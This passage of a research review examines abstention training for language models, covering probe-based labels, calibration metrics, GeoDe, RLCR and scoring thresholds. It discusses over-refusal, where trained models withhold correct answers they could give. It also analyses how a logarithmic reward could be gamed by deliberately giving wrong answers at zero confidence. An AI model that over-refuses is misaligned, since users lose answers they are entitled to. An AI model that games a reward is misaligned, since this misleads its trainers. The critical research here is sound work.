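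### Knowledge that changes during training

A dynamic conflict occurs because the labels describe the model before training, but fine-tuning changes which questions it can answer. To detect this, Zhu and colleagues used "rehearsal training", in which they fine-tuned a model on questions it already answered correctly and with high certainty, then retested it on the whole dataset. Before rehearsal, Llama 3 8B gave the correct option a probability below 0.5 on 5,175 MMLU questions. After rehearsal on 1,000 examples, this probability rose for 69% of those questions.

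The 69% includes any rise, however small, so it does not mean the model learned to answer these questions. The probability rose for only about 13% of the other 8,867 questions. Rehearsal could produce this pattern just by making the model's probabilities less extreme. Ordinary fine-tuning on MMLU raised the model's accuracy on new questions only from 66.8% to 69.5%.

On TriviaQA, the share that improved was 12% to 23%, depending on the number of rehearsal examples. Chance could explain much of this, because the researchers scored each question there by how many of ten sampled answers matched the reference. A question the model gets right 10% of the time has a 34% chance of scoring higher in a second set of ten samples, even if the model has not changed.

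*R-Tuning* shows a clearer shift. Before fine-tuning, LLaMA 13B answered 41.5% of questions correctly on ParaRel, a set of factual questions. After ordinary fine-tuning, it answered 66.5% of new questions from the same domains correctly. Much of this gain probably came from learning how to respond and which answers were common, since the gain was only 7 points on domains outside the training data. Whatever the cause, labels based on the model before fine-tuning were out of date for many questions by the end of it. The replacement variant, trained on those labels, attempted 44.0% of the questions and got 87.1% of them right. Per 100 questions, it gave about 28 fewer wrong answers and about 28 fewer right answers than the model with ordinary fine-tuning.

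CRaFT handles dynamic conflicts by dropping "I don't know" questions on which the model improved during rehearsal. With Llama 3 8B on MMLU, it produced 9.6% wrong answers, compared with 21.6% when training on labels based on correctness alone, but right answers were also lower, at 53.3% compared with 63.9%. CRaFT gave fewer correct answers in seven of eight such comparisons, so it did not reduce over-refusal in the ordinary sense.

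Over-refusal may also have causes other than conflicting labels. In all of Zhu and colleagues' abstention datasets, "I don't know" examples outnumbered "answer" examples by four to one. An and colleagues varied this ratio in a training set of 20,000 questions and found that both right and wrong answers became more common as the share of "answer" examples grew. Fine-tuning can also damage recall by itself. Fine-tuning with correctness-based labels lowered Llama 3 8B's share of correct answers on TriviaQA from 66.8% to 45.4%, but fine-tuning without any "I don't know" labels also lowered it, to 55.0%. More than half of the loss may therefore be unrelated to abstention.

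### The "gray zone"

An and colleagues used a probe to locate the questions whose labels they considered unreliable. They trained it on 10,000 TriviaQA questions to predict, from the hidden state *h* at the end of a question, whether the model would answer correctly. A linear probe divides the space of hidden states with a flat boundary, and the signed distance of a question from that boundary is

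$$d = \frac{w \cdot h + b}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

A positive distance from the boundary predicts a correct answer, and a negative distance predicts a wrong one. The researchers sorted questions into ten groups by distance, ignoring the sign. The probe was most accurate in the farthest group, and its AUROC fell below 0.6 in the nearest. They call the region near the boundary the "gray zone" and argue that lucky guesses and formatting failures make its labels noisy. Models trained on questions from this zone did worse than models trained on questions far from the boundary.

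However, a low AUROC near the boundary does not show that the labels there are wrong, because AUROC would be lower near the boundary than far from it even if every label were correct. Even a perfectly calibrated score discriminates poorly among questions to which it gives similar values. If the probe's estimates were spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6 and matched the actual success rates, the AUROC within that range would be only 0.57. The group farthest from the boundary combines the probe's most confident predictions of success and failure, which are easy to tell apart.

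Some questions in the gray zone are probably mislabelled. The model may get others right on some attempts and wrong on others. For the rest, the probe may be missing information that the hidden state contains. Regrading the answers and sampling new ones would help separate these cases.

Wrong labels can also lie far from the boundary. If a grader always rejects a certain kind of correct answer, a probe trained on its labels can learn to predict the rejection with confidence. The same can happen with facts that a model stores but consistently fails to produce. Removing examples in the gray zone would leave these wrong labels in the training data.

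### What repeated sampling repairs

A developer can reduce the noise by sampling several answers to each question. One rule is to label a question "answer" if at least five of ten samples are correct. A stricter rule keeps only questions on which all ten are correct or all ten are wrong. The table gives the probabilities for independent samples.

| Chance of a correct answer per sample | Labelled "answer" after one sample | Labelled "answer" if 5 of 10 are correct | Kept if all 10 must agree |
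|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | under 0.01% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% | 0.2% |
| 70% | 70% | 95% | 3% |
| 95% | 95% | over 99.9% | 60% |

Drawing ten samples per question almost eliminates labeling errors from lucky guesses on open-ended questions, and corrects most errors from bad luck on questions the model usually gets right. Questions the model gets right about half the time have no correct binary label, and the strict rule removes nearly all of them. When An and colleagues tested the strict rule with Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, it scored 76.2 on their combined measure of answering and abstaining, compared with 75.0 for single-sample labels and 77.6 for questions selected by probe distance.

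Repeated sampling can't correct errors that recur every time. Some of the answers that the probe ranked first in *Inside-Out* never appeared in 1,000 samples, and more samples would only make the "I don't know" label look more certain. A grader with an incomplete list of answers may reject all ten responses. A model that favours option B will appear to know every answer that is B, unless the developer shuffles the options. In the invented example, sampling would remove most of the 20 lucky guesses, but it would correct the labels only for those of the 150 known questions that the model usually answers correctly. Rewording the questions or letting the model reason might recover some of the others.

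Another approach avoids grading by measuring only how much the answers vary. Zhang and colleagues tried this by sampling ten answers and calculating their entropy,

$$u = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

where *p<sub>j</sub>* is the share of samples that gave answer *j*. They labelled the half of the questions with the highest entropy "unsure". In most comparisons, the trained models then ranked their right answers above their wrong ones better than models trained on correctness labels, though LLaMA 13B did worse on MMLU.

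Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, trained six small models to say "I'm not sure" when their confidence was low. They measured confidence by the average log-probability of an answer's tokens, which takes only one answer per question. They then compared this method with correctness-based labels, with the trained models answering similar shares of the questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, 16.4% of the answers were wrong with the confidence-based labels and 14.9% with the correctness-based ones. The difference was not statistically detectable for any of the six models, but with 700 test questions and one training run per version, the study could have missed a modest difference.

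Labels based on consistency or confidence treat confident mistakes as knowledge. Asaria and colleagues report that 36% of all their items had wrong answers that were too confident for the method to flag. This figure must come from a looser threshold than the comparison, where wrong answers made up at most about 7% of all questions. Correctness-based labels would have caught these mistakes, but the method reinforced them by using the model's own answers as training targets.

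### Metrics that reuse the labels

Common measures of abstention repeat the labelling problem in testing. For example, An and colleagues call a test question "known" if the model answered it correctly before abstention training and "unknown" otherwise. They count the trained model's responses as follows.

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | *N*<sub>1</sub> | *N*<sub>2</sub> | *N*<sub>3</sub> |
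| Unknown | no entry | *N*<sub>4</sub> | *N*<sub>5</sub> |

They score answering and abstaining separately. Each score is the harmonic mean of a precision and a recall, and the combined score is the harmonic mean of the two. For abstention, these are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{N_5}{N_3+N_5}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{N_5}{N_4+N_5}$$

The table does not include a correct answer to an "unknown" question, which a model gives when it recalls a fact it previously failed to recall.

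Suppose the invented example's 1,000 questions serve as the test set. A trained model that reproduces the labels exactly gives 470 correct answers, abstains 530 times and gets a perfect combined score of 100. A second model correctly answers all 600 questions it knows and abstains on the 400 it doesn't, which is the ideal outcome. But the metric penalises it for over-refusal because it abstains on 20 questions it had previously guessed correctly. The second model scores about 98 if the evaluator ignores its 150 newly correct answers, and about 83 if the evaluator counts them as failures to abstain. Either way, it scores lower than the first model, which withholds those 150 correct answers.

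Zhu and colleagues make a similar criticism of the "truthful rate" in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, which also sorts questions by the original model's performance. They propose a score that uses only the overall shares of correct answers, *P<sub>c</sub>*, and wrong answers, *P<sub>w</sub>*. Their geometric definition simplifies to

$$\text{THS} = P_c^{\text{new}} - P_w^{\text{new}} \cdot \frac{P_c^{\text{old}}}{P_w^{\text{old}}}$$

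This score correctly ranks the ideal model in the example (0.60) above the model that reproduces the labels (0.47).

However, the score depends on the original model, whose ratio of right to wrong answers sets the penalty for each error. For Llama 3 8B, a wrong answer cancels 4.1 right ones on the science questions of ARC-Challenge but only 0.7 on Natural Questions. The penalty also affects CRaFT's lead over plain correctness labels. On MMLU, where a wrong answer cancels about two right ones, CRaFT scores 34.0 and plain correctness labels score 20.4. If a wrong answer cancelled one right answer, the scores would be 43.7 and 42.3.

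## Fine-tuning experiments: labels from internal states against labels from answers

Developers who distrust labels based on whether the model answers correctly could derive them from the model's hidden states instead. The cleanest comparison would train two copies of the same model on the same questions and change only the source of the labels. Few experiments do this; most also change which questions stay in the training set, or train the model to state its confidence instead of abstaining.

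### GeoDe: training on questions far from a probe's boundary

An and colleagues blamed unreliable labels on a "gray zone" near a probe's boundary and designed a method, GeoDe, to remove the questions in that zone.

1. The model answers 10,000 TriviaQA questions, and the researchers mark each answer right or wrong.
2. They fit a linear probe that predicts these marks from a final-layer hidden state. One version of GeoDe uses the state at the last token of the question, and the other uses the state at the last token of the answer.
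3. They calculate the distance from the probe's boundary for each of the other 77,622 training questions and keep the 25% that lie farthest away, on either side.
4. If the probe predicts a correct answer to a question they have kept, the training target is the reference answer. Otherwise it is "I don't know".
5. They fine-tune the model on these pairs.

An and colleagues compared GeoDe with R-Tuning, which labels questions by whether the model answers them correctly, and with Probe-Tuning, which labels them by the probe's prediction but keeps those near the boundary. The table gives reliability, their combined score for answering and abstaining. All the training questions came from TriviaQA, so the other three sets test transfer.

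| Model and method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3 8B** | | | | |
| R-Tuning | 74.4 | 58.7 | 63.5 | 25.4 |
| Probe-Tuning, question token | 75.7 | 62.5 | 64.5 | 22.6 |
| Probe-Tuning, answer token | 73.4 | 56.9 | 66.1 | 30.9 |
| GeoDe, question token | 77.1 | 64.0 | 68.3 | 30.7 |
| GeoDe, answer token | 76.7 | 63.3 | 69.3 | 31.2 |
| **Qwen3-8B** | | | | |
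| R-Tuning | 75.0 | 58.7 | 59.3 | 21.0 |
| Probe-Tuning, question token | 73.3 | 59.4 | 58.5 | 21.0 |
| Probe-Tuning, answer token | 74.1 | 58.1 | 60.0 | 20.6 |
| GeoDe, question token | 77.6 | 61.6 | 59.8 | 21.7 |
| GeoDe, answer token | 75.6 | 60.0 | 61.6 | 22.8 |

R-Tuning and Probe-Tuning differ only in the source of the labels, and neither is consistently better. Across the 16 comparisons, switching to probe labels raised the score seven times, lowered it eight times and left it unchanged once, for an average gain of about 0.4 points. Discarding questions near the boundary raised the score in all 16 comparisons, by an average of 2.7 points. Most of GeoDe's advantage therefore comes from discarding these questions, not from the internal labels.

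The strict sampling rule keeps a question only if all ten sampled answers are right or all ten are wrong, so it also discards ambiguous questions, without needing a probe. An and colleagues call it inferior to GeoDe, but with Qwen3-8B only the question-token version of GeoDe outperformed it. The answer-token version did slightly worse than the sampling rule on TriviaQA and equally well on Natural Questions. The question-token version also has a practical advantage, because it needs one pass through each question instead of ten sampled answers.

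The experiments lack a control model trained on the farthest 25% of questions with correctness-based labels. The probe is most accurate on these questions, so the two kinds of label would mostly agree and the results would probably be close. The main comparison also omits the simplest alternative, using the probe to decide when the model should abstain, without fine-tuning.

GeoDe's labels also depend partly on the model's answers, because its probe was trained on graded answers. The probe therefore predicts whether the model will answer correctly, rather than whether it has stored the fact.

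GeoDe's score depends heavily on the share of questions kept. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, it was 68.1 at 6.25%, 77.6 at 25% and 75.4 at 75%. The researchers compared these shares on the same test sets they used for the main comparison, so choosing 25% may have slightly inflated GeoDe's lead. On the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, GeoDe led R-Tuning only 69.5 to 68.7 on TriviaQA and trailed 53.8 to 54.1 on Natural Questions, although the paper describes GeoDe as ahead on every benchmark.

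A higher reliability score also doesn't guarantee a better trade-off between avoiding wrong answers and keeping right ones. With a passage containing the answer added to each prompt, the answer-token version scored 69.3 and R-Tuning scored 63.7, but the answer-token version gave 2.6 fewer wrong answers and 5.2 fewer right answers per 100 questions than R-Tuning.

### Long-form text filtered by a probe

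An and colleagues took the idea for Probe-Tuning from *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (Newman, Ravichander and colleagues, 2025), which studied longer texts and had cleaner controls. Newman's team asked what text a developer should fine-tune on to make a model's biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms more accurate. They tested three models of about 7 billion parameters.

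The training text came either from Wikipedia or from the model itself, which wrote ten texts about each subject. Another model split each text into single claims. The researchers then filtered the claims with either a document check, which kept those that the Wikipedia article supported, or a linear probe, which kept those that it classified as true from the model's own hidden states. A language model merged the surviving claims into a new text. If none survived, the training target was a refusal, such as "I'm sorry, I don't know much about [the person]." The researchers used the same number of claims in every condition, because shorter texts tend to contain a smaller share of errors.

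These are the results for biographies by Mistral 7B. Factuality is the percentage of claims that the Wikipedia article supports.

| Training text | Claims chosen by | Factuality (%) | Claims per response | Abstention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 29.6 | 63.1 | 1.2 |
| Wikipedia | no filter | 54.9 | 10.1 | 26.9 |
| Wikipedia | probe | 66.9 | 10.6 | 32.2 |
| Model's own | random choice | 53.4 | 12.5 | 28.5 |
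| Model's own | document check | 69.5 | 11.2 | 27.6 |
| Model's own | probe | 76.6 | 10.5 | 29.3 |

Newman and colleagues' Epistemic Training, the method in the last row, was 7.1 points more factual than training on claims that passed the document check, with almost the same length and abstention rate. The probe's advantage is more convincing because the document check was also used to grade the final texts, which should have favoured the model trained on claims that passed it. The advantage is also surprising, because the probe-filtered training text was less accurate by the same check.

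Newman and colleagues suggest that claims unfamiliar to a model make it more likely to invent others, and that the probe removes the unfamiliar ones. But the probe may also have favoured vaguer claims. The researchers examined about 100 biographical claims on which the filters disagreed, and those that only the probe accepted tended to be less detailed. A claim that someone was a politician is more likely to be true than one that also names the constituency. The researchers matched the number of claims but not how specific they were, so some of the gain could come from teaching the model to be less specific.

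Fine-tuning on randomly chosen claims accounted for 24 of the 47 points of improvement, probably because the model learned to write less and refuse more. Before Epistemic Training, the model's long biographies contained roughly 19 correct claims each, compared with about 8 afterward, so the trained model is more reliable but much less informative.

The probe's lead over the document check in factuality ranged from 0.1 to 7.9 points across the nine combinations of model and subject. The smallest lead was for plot summaries by Llama 2 7B, where factuality was 59.2% with the probe and 59.1% with the document check, and abstention rates were 7.4% and 6.2%. The largest was for Mistral's medical definitions, but abstention also rose from 3.3% to 18.3% and varied widely between training runs, so some of the gain may come from the model declining to define difficult terms. For Llama 2 biographies,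 the probe rejected every claim taken from Wikipedia, leaving nothing to train on.

When the researchers trained on one kind of text and tested on another, the probe's advantage usually shrank. It was ahead in 11 of 12 tests, but by less than a percentage point in four. For example, Mistral models trained on biographies scored 53.6% for factuality on medical definitions after probe filtering and 52.9% after the document check. The probe again depended on outside labels, since the researchers had trained it on the document check's results for other subjects.

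### Training a model to state its probe score

A probe gives a probability rather than the yes-or-no decision that an abstention label forces. Xi and colleagues found that their probe was much better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, and they trained the model to state the probe's estimate. Users could then get that estimate without access to the model's hidden states.

The researchers sampled 20 responses from the reasoning model for each TriviaQA training question and scored every response with the probe. They replaced the confidence figures in the reasoning and at the end of each response with the probe's score. In one example, Qwen3-14B wrongly named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture and gave a confidence of 85. The probe's score was 0.665, so the researchers changed both mentions of 85 to 66 and left the wrong answer in place. A judge model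 rejected responses whose wording no longer fitted the number, such as "definitely true" beside a confidence of 35. The researchers then fine-tuned the base version of the model on 10,000 of the remaining responses.

To isolate the effect of the label, they repeated the procedure with two other labels: empirical accuracy, the share of sampled answers to a question that are correct, and answer frequency, the share that agree with the given answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Another version kept the model's original confidence. The table shows the results for Qwen, where "new sets" is the average over EntityQuestions, NQ-open and SimpleQA-Verified.

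| Confidence used in training | TriviaQA ECE | New sets ECE | New sets AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Original confidence | 0.159 | 0.522 | 0.723 |
| Empirical accuracy | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Answer frequency | 0.063 | 0.236 | 0.753 |
| Probe score of each response | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Average probe score for the question | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 |

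This is the best evidence that labels from hidden states can be better than labels from answers. On the new sets, training on probe scores left half as much calibration error as training on empirical accuracy. Averaging the scores for each question reduced the error further, as we would expect from a probe that mainly detects which questions a model can answer. The advantage was less consistent with Ministral-3-8B. Training on individual probe scores gave an ECE of 0.140 on the new sets, compared with 0.169 for answer frequency and 0.251 for empirical accuracy. Averaging the scores lowered it to 0.089.

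### Why a more accurate label can train a worse model

On MMLU training questions, empirical accuracy estimated the model's true success rate more closely than the probe did, with a typical error of 0.066 against 0.255. But on new MMLU questions, the model trained on empirical accuracy was less well calibrated than the one trained on probe scores, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.109 against 0.023.

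Xi and colleagues looked for the cause by combining the two labels. One hybrid ranked the training responses by empirical accuracy but gave them the less extreme values of the probe scores. This lowered the ECE on TriviaQA from 0.096 to 0.047 but did not help on the new sets (0.228 before and 0.233 after). The other hybrid ranked the responses by probe score and used the values from empirical accuracy. It lowered the ECE on the new sets to 0.145, about 70% of the way to the result with ordinary probe scores. Most of the improvement came from questions the model almost never answered correctly.

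Their explanation is that a model can learn only the part of a label that it can predict from the question. The success rate *a<sub>q</sub>* on a question *q* has a part that the hidden state *h<sub>q</sub>* encodes and a remainder *r<sub>q</sub>* that it does not:

$$a_q = f(h_q) + r_q$$

The probe's score approximates *f(h<sub>q</sub>)*, a pattern that carries over to new questions. Empirical accuracy also includes *r<sub>q</sub>*, which the model can fit only by memorising individual questions. Suppose a model always names one obscure singer's record company correctly, though its hidden state doesn't distinguish her from singers whose record companies it can't name. A training label of 100% is right for that question, but training on it encourages high confidence about the other singers. Consistent with this, the trained models fitted labels ranked by the probe more closely than labels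 based on empirical accuracy.

If this is right, the advantage should shrink with more training data, because the unpredictable parts of the labels tend to average out over many similar questions. It may also mean that any well-smoothed label would work. Ashuach and colleagues found that another model's hidden states often predicted success on factual questions about as well as a model's own. Xi and colleagues' main comparison does not include a model trained on another model's probe scores or on scores from a classifier that reads only the text, so it does not show that the labels have to come from the model's own hidden states.

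Training on correctness can also do as well as training on probe scores if the loss is different. ConfTuner trains the final confidence score directly on whether each answer was right, using a version of the Brier score. In Xi and colleagues' single run with Qwen, it had an ECE of 0.125 on the new sets and the best AUROC of any method, 0.815. ConfTuner started from the instruction-tuned model. When Xi and colleagues started from that model instead of the base model and trained on probe scores, the ECE was 0.135 and the AUROC was 0.774.

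ConfTuner's drawback is inconsistency. When a response also mentioned a confidence during the reasoning, that number differed from the final one by more than 20 points in 28.0% of cases, compared with 0.1% after training on probe scores. Neither approach solves the problem of confident errors, and a model trained on the York example would learn to give 66% confidence to a wrong answer.

### Labels from token probabilities and repeated samples

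Asaria and colleagues' confidence-based labels require no graded answers, unlike a probe, which must be trained on them. These labels gave a slightly lower error rate than correctness-based labels in five of the six models, but none of the differences was statistically detectable.

That is weaker than showing the methods are equivalent, which would require a test that rules out differences above a chosen size. Asaria and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the models did not answer exactly the same share of questions. They did not compare the trained models against the original models with their low-confidence answers withheld.

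Both methods caused heavy over-refusal. With confidence-based labels, Qwen3-4B answered 9% of the questions and got 18.5% of those wrong. Assuming the untrained models answered everything, Qwen's correct answers fell from 34 to about 7 per 100 questions, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from about 56 to 32. A control that gave extra weight to the answers on low-confidence questions, instead of replacing them with "I'm not sure", did not reduce errors. Asaria and colleagues take this as evidence that the gain comes from calibration and not memorisation, but the control is weak because a model trained only on answers would not be expected to start abstaining.

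*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* shows how easily the choice of training examples can decide the result. Jon-Paul Cacioli trained Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence based on how many of ten sampled answers were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. He registered his method and success criteria before collecting the evaluation data. To avoid training on wrong answers, he kept only the 1,107 of 2,000 questions whose most common answer was correct.

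The registered experiment failed. After training, the model's stated confidence separated right from wrong TriviaQA answers with an AUROC of 0.509, down from 0.554, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter had removed nearly all the low-confidence examples, so the model could do well in training by always stating a confidence near 95%.

Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, a change he had not preregistered. The AUROC rose to 0.774, compared with 0.501 for a control in which the same confidence labels were shuffled among the questions. The model had learned something about correctness, but its stated confidence was almost always either 5% or 95%. Answers given at 95% were right 77.1% of the time and those at 5% were right 22.3% of the time, which implies an ECE of about 0.18. Accuracy stayed low, at 49.7%. On MMLU the AUROC was only 0.616. Accuracy there rose from 54.2%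 to 77.4%, but the training had also changed the format of the answers.

The paper describes its labels as coming from the model's own consistency, but counting correct samples requires the reference answers, so the labels are based on correctness, averaged over ten attempts. Its claim that ten samples can separate right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.999 has the same problem, because no developer could achieve this without already knowing the answers.

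A follow-up, *Making LLMs Say What They Know* (Cacioli, 2026), used a probe to set the training targets instead, and tested eight models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. In models of up to 32 billion parameters, stated confidence after training recovered 91% to 115% of the probe's ability to separate right from wrong answers. Above 100%, stated confidence separated them better than the probe did. At 70 billion parameters, a two-stage version closed 66% of the gap, but only when Cacioli read the confidence from token probabilities instead of from the number in the text.

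The follow-up covers larger models than most of this research, and Cacioli repeated the training with several random seeds for three model families. AUROC was 0.757 on Natural Questions and 0.834 on PopQA, which asks about entities of varying popularity. He used neither dataset for training. But the follow-up changed the models and the training procedure as well as the labels, so its success does not show that the Gemma study failed for lack of probe targets. Removing the filter had already made that experiment work without probe targets.

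### Rewarding calibrated confidence directly

Reinforcement learning offers a way to train stated confidence without building any labels in advance. The model answers and states a confidence, and the training rewards the combination. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose a method called RLCR, which gives one point for a correct answer and subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence *q*:

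$$R = c - (q - c)^2, \qquad c = 1 \text{ if correct, } 0 \text{ if wrong}$$

A model might seem able to exploit this by giving an answer it knows to be wrong with a confidence of zero. The expected reward shows why that does not pay. If an answer has a probability *p* of being correct, then

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p(2q - q^2) - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2$$

The average reward is highest when the stated confidence *q* equals *p*, the probability that the answer is right. It is then *p*², so the answer most likely to be right gets the highest reward. An answer with a 50% chance of being right gets 0.25 on average, while a deliberately wrong one given with zero confidence gets 0. If the logarithmic score replaced the squared error, the answer most likely to be right would not always get the highest reward. The 50% answer would get 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so the model would do better by giving the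 wrong answer with zero confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a modified version of HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the prompts. They compared RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers, and added several confidence scores to the ordinary model. The "other sets" are six benchmarks covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

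| Source of confidence | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other sets ECE | Other sets AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, stated | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary training, answer tokens | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary training, linear probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Ordinary training, separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR, stated | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

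Accuracy on HotpotQA was almost the same with RLCR (62.1%) as with ordinary training (63.0%). RLCR had the lowest ECE in both tests, lower even than the separate classifier, which was a second full language model trained only to judge answers. Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR transfers better because the model reasons in writing about its uncertainty, and because its confidence has to keep adapting as its answers improve during training.

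These results make a good case for rewarding calibrated output, but they are a poor test of internal confidence. The probe's AUROC was 0.55, barely above chance, and it used only the final layer, although Xi and colleagues found a stronger signal in earlier layers. Many of the HotpotQA questions also test whether the prompt contains enough information, not whether the model has stored a fact. RLCR's ECE of 0.21 on the other sets is still large. Neither study compared RLCR with training on probe scores in the same model, so they don't show which works better.

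Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, tested a reward of 2*q* − *q*² for correct answers and −*q*² for wrong ones, which is the RLCR reward written out case by case. On factual questions, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of errors that the model made with high confidence fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

Guo and colleagues argue that the training sharpened a signal the model already had. Before training, the model's later layers favoured high confidence figures for both right and wrong answers. Afterwards, wrong answers led to low figures, although the hidden states as a whole had changed little. This fits their explanation, but training could also have taught the model a new way to estimate its accuracy without changing most of its hidden states. A stronger test would use a probe on the original model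 to predict which answers would lose confidence after training.

They also trained a model to insert a marker whenever its reasoning became unreliable, so that a search tool could run before the model answered. The reward was 5 for a correct answer without the marker, 3.5 for a correct answer with it, 0 for a wrong answer with it and −2 for a wrong answer without it. The share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38.0% to 58.7%.

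Accuracy across six datasets also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%, but formatting may explain the whole gain. The researchers graded only the final answer line, and the share of responses that included one rose from 58.9% to 99.9%. Among responses with an answer line, accuracy was about 30% before training and 29% after.

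## Should abstention training target internal knowledge or output behaviour?

Training labels can record whether the model's answer is likely to be right or whether the model has stored the fact. These labels differ whenever a model has stored a fact but can't produce it. Some researchers would avoid choosing between them by training models to answer while honestly expressing doubt, or by improving recall first so that models can produce more of the facts they store.

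### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *c* points, and abstaining scores 0. If *p* is the chance that the model's answer is correct, the expected score for answering is *p* − *c*(1 − *p*). Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero:

$$p - c(1-p) > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the model should answer only when *p* is above 0.75. If there is no penalty for errors, the threshold is zero and the model should always answer. The value of *c* depends on how much harm an error does, so a medical service would set it higher than a quiz app.

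Here *p* refers to the answer the model will give. In the Volvo B58 example, the probe on Gemma's hidden states ranked "Volvo Buses" first, but the model's usual answer was "BMW". The stored fact doesn't help a user who receives "BMW", so that fact alone does not justify answering.

Hidden states can still give the better estimate of *p*. Gemma generated "BMW" with a probability of 0.761, so the answer would narrowly pass a threshold of 0.75 on that probability. The probe scored "BMW" at 0.024 and would have blocked it. This is one hand-picked example with an uncalibrated probe, but Xi and colleagues found a related pattern across many questions. On 13.4% of their questions, the probe's average score was far higher than the share of samples that gave the same answer. Agreement between samples underestimated accuracy on these questions by 0.38, while the probe's scores were close to the actual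 accuracy.

A developer can aim for correct output and still use hidden states to predict whether the output will be correct. Much of the apparent disagreement between "internal" and "output" training comes from treating the choice of goal and the choice of predictor as one decision.

### Training on whether the answer is right

The argument for training on answers is that users receive text rather than hidden states. Anyone with a reference answer can check the text, so developers can express their goal directly with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, −*c* for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. This training needs no probe, because the network can learn to use whatever information its hidden states contain.

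In practice, many tests set *c* to zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is a main reason models keep guessing. If a grader gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining. A model that doesn't know a person's birthday should still name a date, since it has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

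They propose that benchmarks state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error, which is the same rule solved for *c*. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) Without a stated threshold, models use very different ones. Among the models that answered directly in Kumaran's experiments, abstention rates on SimpleQA ranged from 9% to 72%, although every model abstained more often on questions it had answered wrongly.

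A model that accurately estimates *p*, the probability that its answer is correct, could adapt to any confidence threshold for answering. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration and suggest auditing it by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds. When Kumaran, Daw and colleagues gave GPT-4o explicit thresholds, they found that it had only part of this ability.

Kalai and colleagues' incentive argument is a proof about scores. They did not train models under different grading schemes to measure how much guessing would fall. The RLCR experiments make their explanation more plausible, because adding a miscalibration penalty to the reward greatly improved the calibration of stated confidence with little loss of accuracy.

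Some training rewards discourage abstention even more strongly than these benchmarks do. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to recognise questions that nobody could answer from the information given, such as a maths problem with an undefined variable. On questions that did have an answer, the model earned 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know". If abstaining earns *a* points, the threshold becomes

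$$p > \frac{c+a}{1+c}$$

With *c* = 0 and *a* = −1, the threshold is −1, so the model should answer no matter how unsure it is. On unanswerable questions, "I don't know" scored 0.3 points, or 1 point if the model also explained correctly what was missing. This reward trains a model to recognise unanswerable questions and to guess when a question is answerable but too hard.

Liang and colleagues added the −1 to prevent underconfidence, which is a danger when errors are heavily penalised. The models in *Inside-Out* answered about 21% of questions correctly with greedy decoding. With a penalty of 3 points per error, answering every question would score 0.21 − 3(0.79), or −2.16 points per question. A model that couldn't distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones would score best by never answering.

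Another objection is that labels go out of date as training changes what the model can recall, which Yona and colleagues call the bootstrapping paradox. This is a good reason to avoid a dataset labelled once at the start, but a weaker objection to rewarding answers, because reinforcement learning grades new answers throughout training.

### Training on what the model encodes

The argument for targeting internal knowledge is that training a model to say "I don't know" when it has stored the answer teaches it to withhold knowledge that better prompting or training might have brought out. On this view, developers should find out what the model has stored and train it to say "I don't know" only when it hasn't stored the answer.

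What a model knows internally may also affect which answers are safe to teach it. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a model on new facts can reduce hallucinations at first and increase them later. Training a model on the answer to a question may be harmless if it already knows the fact, but may encourage it to make things up if it doesn't. Checking whether the model's answers are correct can't distinguish these cases when it gets both questions wrong.

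The decision rule is a serious problem for this position. If the model learns to answer the Volvo question because it has encoded the fact, and then says "BMW", it loses 3 points, whereas abstaining would have lost none. A defender can reply that the training example contains the words "Volvo Buses", so the model learns the right answer as well as the decision to give one. That solves the problem for questions in the training set, but for new questions it works only if the training improves recall in general. Ma and Hewitt did improve accuracy on new trivia questions, but by rewarding correct answers, without first identifying which facts the model had stored.

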